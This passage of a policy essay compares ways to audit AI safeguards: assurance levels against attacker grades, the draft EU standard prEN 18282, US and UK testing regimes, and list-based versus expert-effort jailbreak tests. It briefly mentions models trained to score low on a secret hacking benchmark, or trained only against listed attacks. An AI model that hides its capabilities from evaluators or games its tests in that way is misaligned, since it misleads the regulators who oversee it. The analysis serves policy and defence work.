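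AAL-1 corresponds to current best practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend it for frontier AI in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons. One contributor works for UL Solutions, which also tests gun safes.

An assurance level (AAL) describes how much auditors checked for themselves, not which attacker a company can withstand. A company that claims RAND's SL4 and has an AAL-1 audit promises to withstand a stronger attacker than one that claims SL2 and has an AAL-2 audit, but its auditors have taken more of that claim on trust. A buyer needs both numbers and could easily confuse them.

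The higher levels of Common Criteria assume a stronger attacker and also require a more thorough search, so the scheme partly merges these two dimensions. Merging them makes a certificate simpler and avoids promises to resist a state agency that are based on a short interview. Keeping them separate is more useful for AI at present, because companies already make claims about strong attackers that no auditor can yet fully check.

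Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover errors, unintended behaviour and social harms such as addiction, as well as security against attackers. An attacker grade would make no sense for most of these, which is a good reason not to build a general auditing scheme around attackers, as long as the part about misuse and theft still specifies the attackers.

### Official standards in progress

The draft European standard prEN 18282, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), is the official document that comes closest to an attack list. It covers AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, though developers can use it for others. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC sent it out for comment in May 2026 and plan to publish it in January 2027.

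The draft covers four kinds of attack: corrupting the training data, corrupting the model itself, feeding the model inputs that cause mistakes, and extracting confidential information. Flaws in the model's design are a fifth category. For each category, the draft gives measures to prevent, detect, respond to and repair the problem, and to limit the damage. A separate part covers threats to generative models.

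These are open entries, like "drilling" on a lock's certificate, and testers have to identify the relevant ones for each system. The part on adversarial testing also has a clause on the attacker's knowledge, one of the five Common Criteria factors, but no separate ones on time, skill or budget. The draft therefore specifies kinds of attack and some features, but only part of an attacker grade. It explicitly offers no guarantee against all possible attacks.

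The standard could still have more legal force than any of the attacker grades. Once the EU cites a standard of this kind in its Official Journal, a developer that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Where a technique is not reasonably attainable, developers may use other measures if they justify this in their documentation. The standard's effect will depend in large part on how strictly anyone reviews those justifications.

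The US government has so far tested AI models as possible attackers, measuring how well they can carry out cyberattacks rather than how hard their safeguards are to defeat. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported in August that the White House had completed a framework for assessing models this way before release.

The benchmark is classified. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), participating developers whose models reach its threshold are asked to give the government access up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The federation wants federally funded research centres to act as outside assessors, so that someone with technical expertise can catch errors. Secrecy prevents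 developers from training a model to score low on the benchmark, but it also keeps buyers from learning anything from the result.

Voluntary American rules for the companies themselves are at an earlier stage. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, describes a document that the White House and several developers released in autumn 2026 as a path toward self-regulation. Londono considers it positive in many ways but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. If the eventual standard lists only features and procedures, assessors will be able to confirm that a control exists and works as described, but not which attackers it would stop.

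Britain has not chosen a design either. In October 2026, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* set out the practices and controls, which are also features, that AISI considers most urgent, partly because risks now appear during a model's development. AISI says it does not seek to impose requirements, but hopes the resulting best practice could later inform formal standards.

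It would have trouble enforcing them in any case. AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British AI safety rules in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), including the lack of powers of access and of independent verification of companies' safety claims. The lack of access matters more for a grade than for a list, because anyone with an ordinary account can run known jailbreaks on a public model, but an evaluator who wants to measure expert effort before release needs the developer's cooperation.

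### Lists and grades as legal requirements

A regulator has several good reasons to prefer a list of attacks. Testing against a list is cheap. FAR.AI's random search cost a few thousand dollars in fees for each of the two models it broke. Every company faces the same attacks, so the results are easy to compare, and a second laboratory can repeat the test. If a developer disputes the result, both sides can read the particular answers in dispute, although automated judges make enough mistakes that there is still room for disagreement.

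By contrast, the outcome of an effort test depends partly on luck. Suppose the law requires that experts take at least 100 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak. The regulator gives each tester 40 hours and fails the model if anyone succeeds. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, the probability that nobody succeeds in *t* total hours of testing is *e*^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the true average.

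| Test | Weak model (average 40 hours) wrongly passes | Strong model (average 400 hours) wrongly fails |
|---|---|---|
| One tester | 37% | 10% |
| Three testers | 5% | 26% |

More testers catch more weak models but also fail more strong ones. The regulator can reduce both errors by letting the testers continue after the first success and counting the jailbreaks they find, but this takes more time. At an assumed $200 an hour, three testers would cost $24,000, which is little for a company that trains frontier models. Skilled testers and early access are probably harder to get than the money.

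If a law lists the exact attacks a model must withstand, a developer can train the model against those alone. But companies reasonably expect to know the rules in advance. An AI regulator could address both problems by publishing only the classes of attack, as smartcard certifiers do, and drawing new variants for each test.

A grade is easier to enforce than a fixed list of attacks in one respect, because any working attack below the threshold counts against the product, whoever thought of it. If a law required a product to resist attack for 100 hours and a stranger published a jailbreak found in an afternoon, the regulator would have evidence of a violation, though not proof, since the stranger might have been lucky. Under a law based on a fixed list, the same jailbreak would be evidence of a violation only if it was on the list.

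The grade also keeps the political choice visible. Whether a model should withstand a bored student, a criminal gang or a state depends on how much harm the model could do and how much the public is willing to pay for protection. A legislature can debate that without understanding any jailbreak. A committee that writes a list makes the same choice when it decides which attacks are too unusual to include, but few people outside the committee will notice.

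RAND warned that a company can follow flexible instructions and remain insecure because they are too vague, while detailed requirements can distract it from its own weaknesses. For jailbreaks, a regulator could reduce both risks by first testing models against a list of attacks, then sending those that pass and could do serious harm to expert attackers with a stated budget. That way, the experts wouldn't spend time on weaknesses that an automated search can find.
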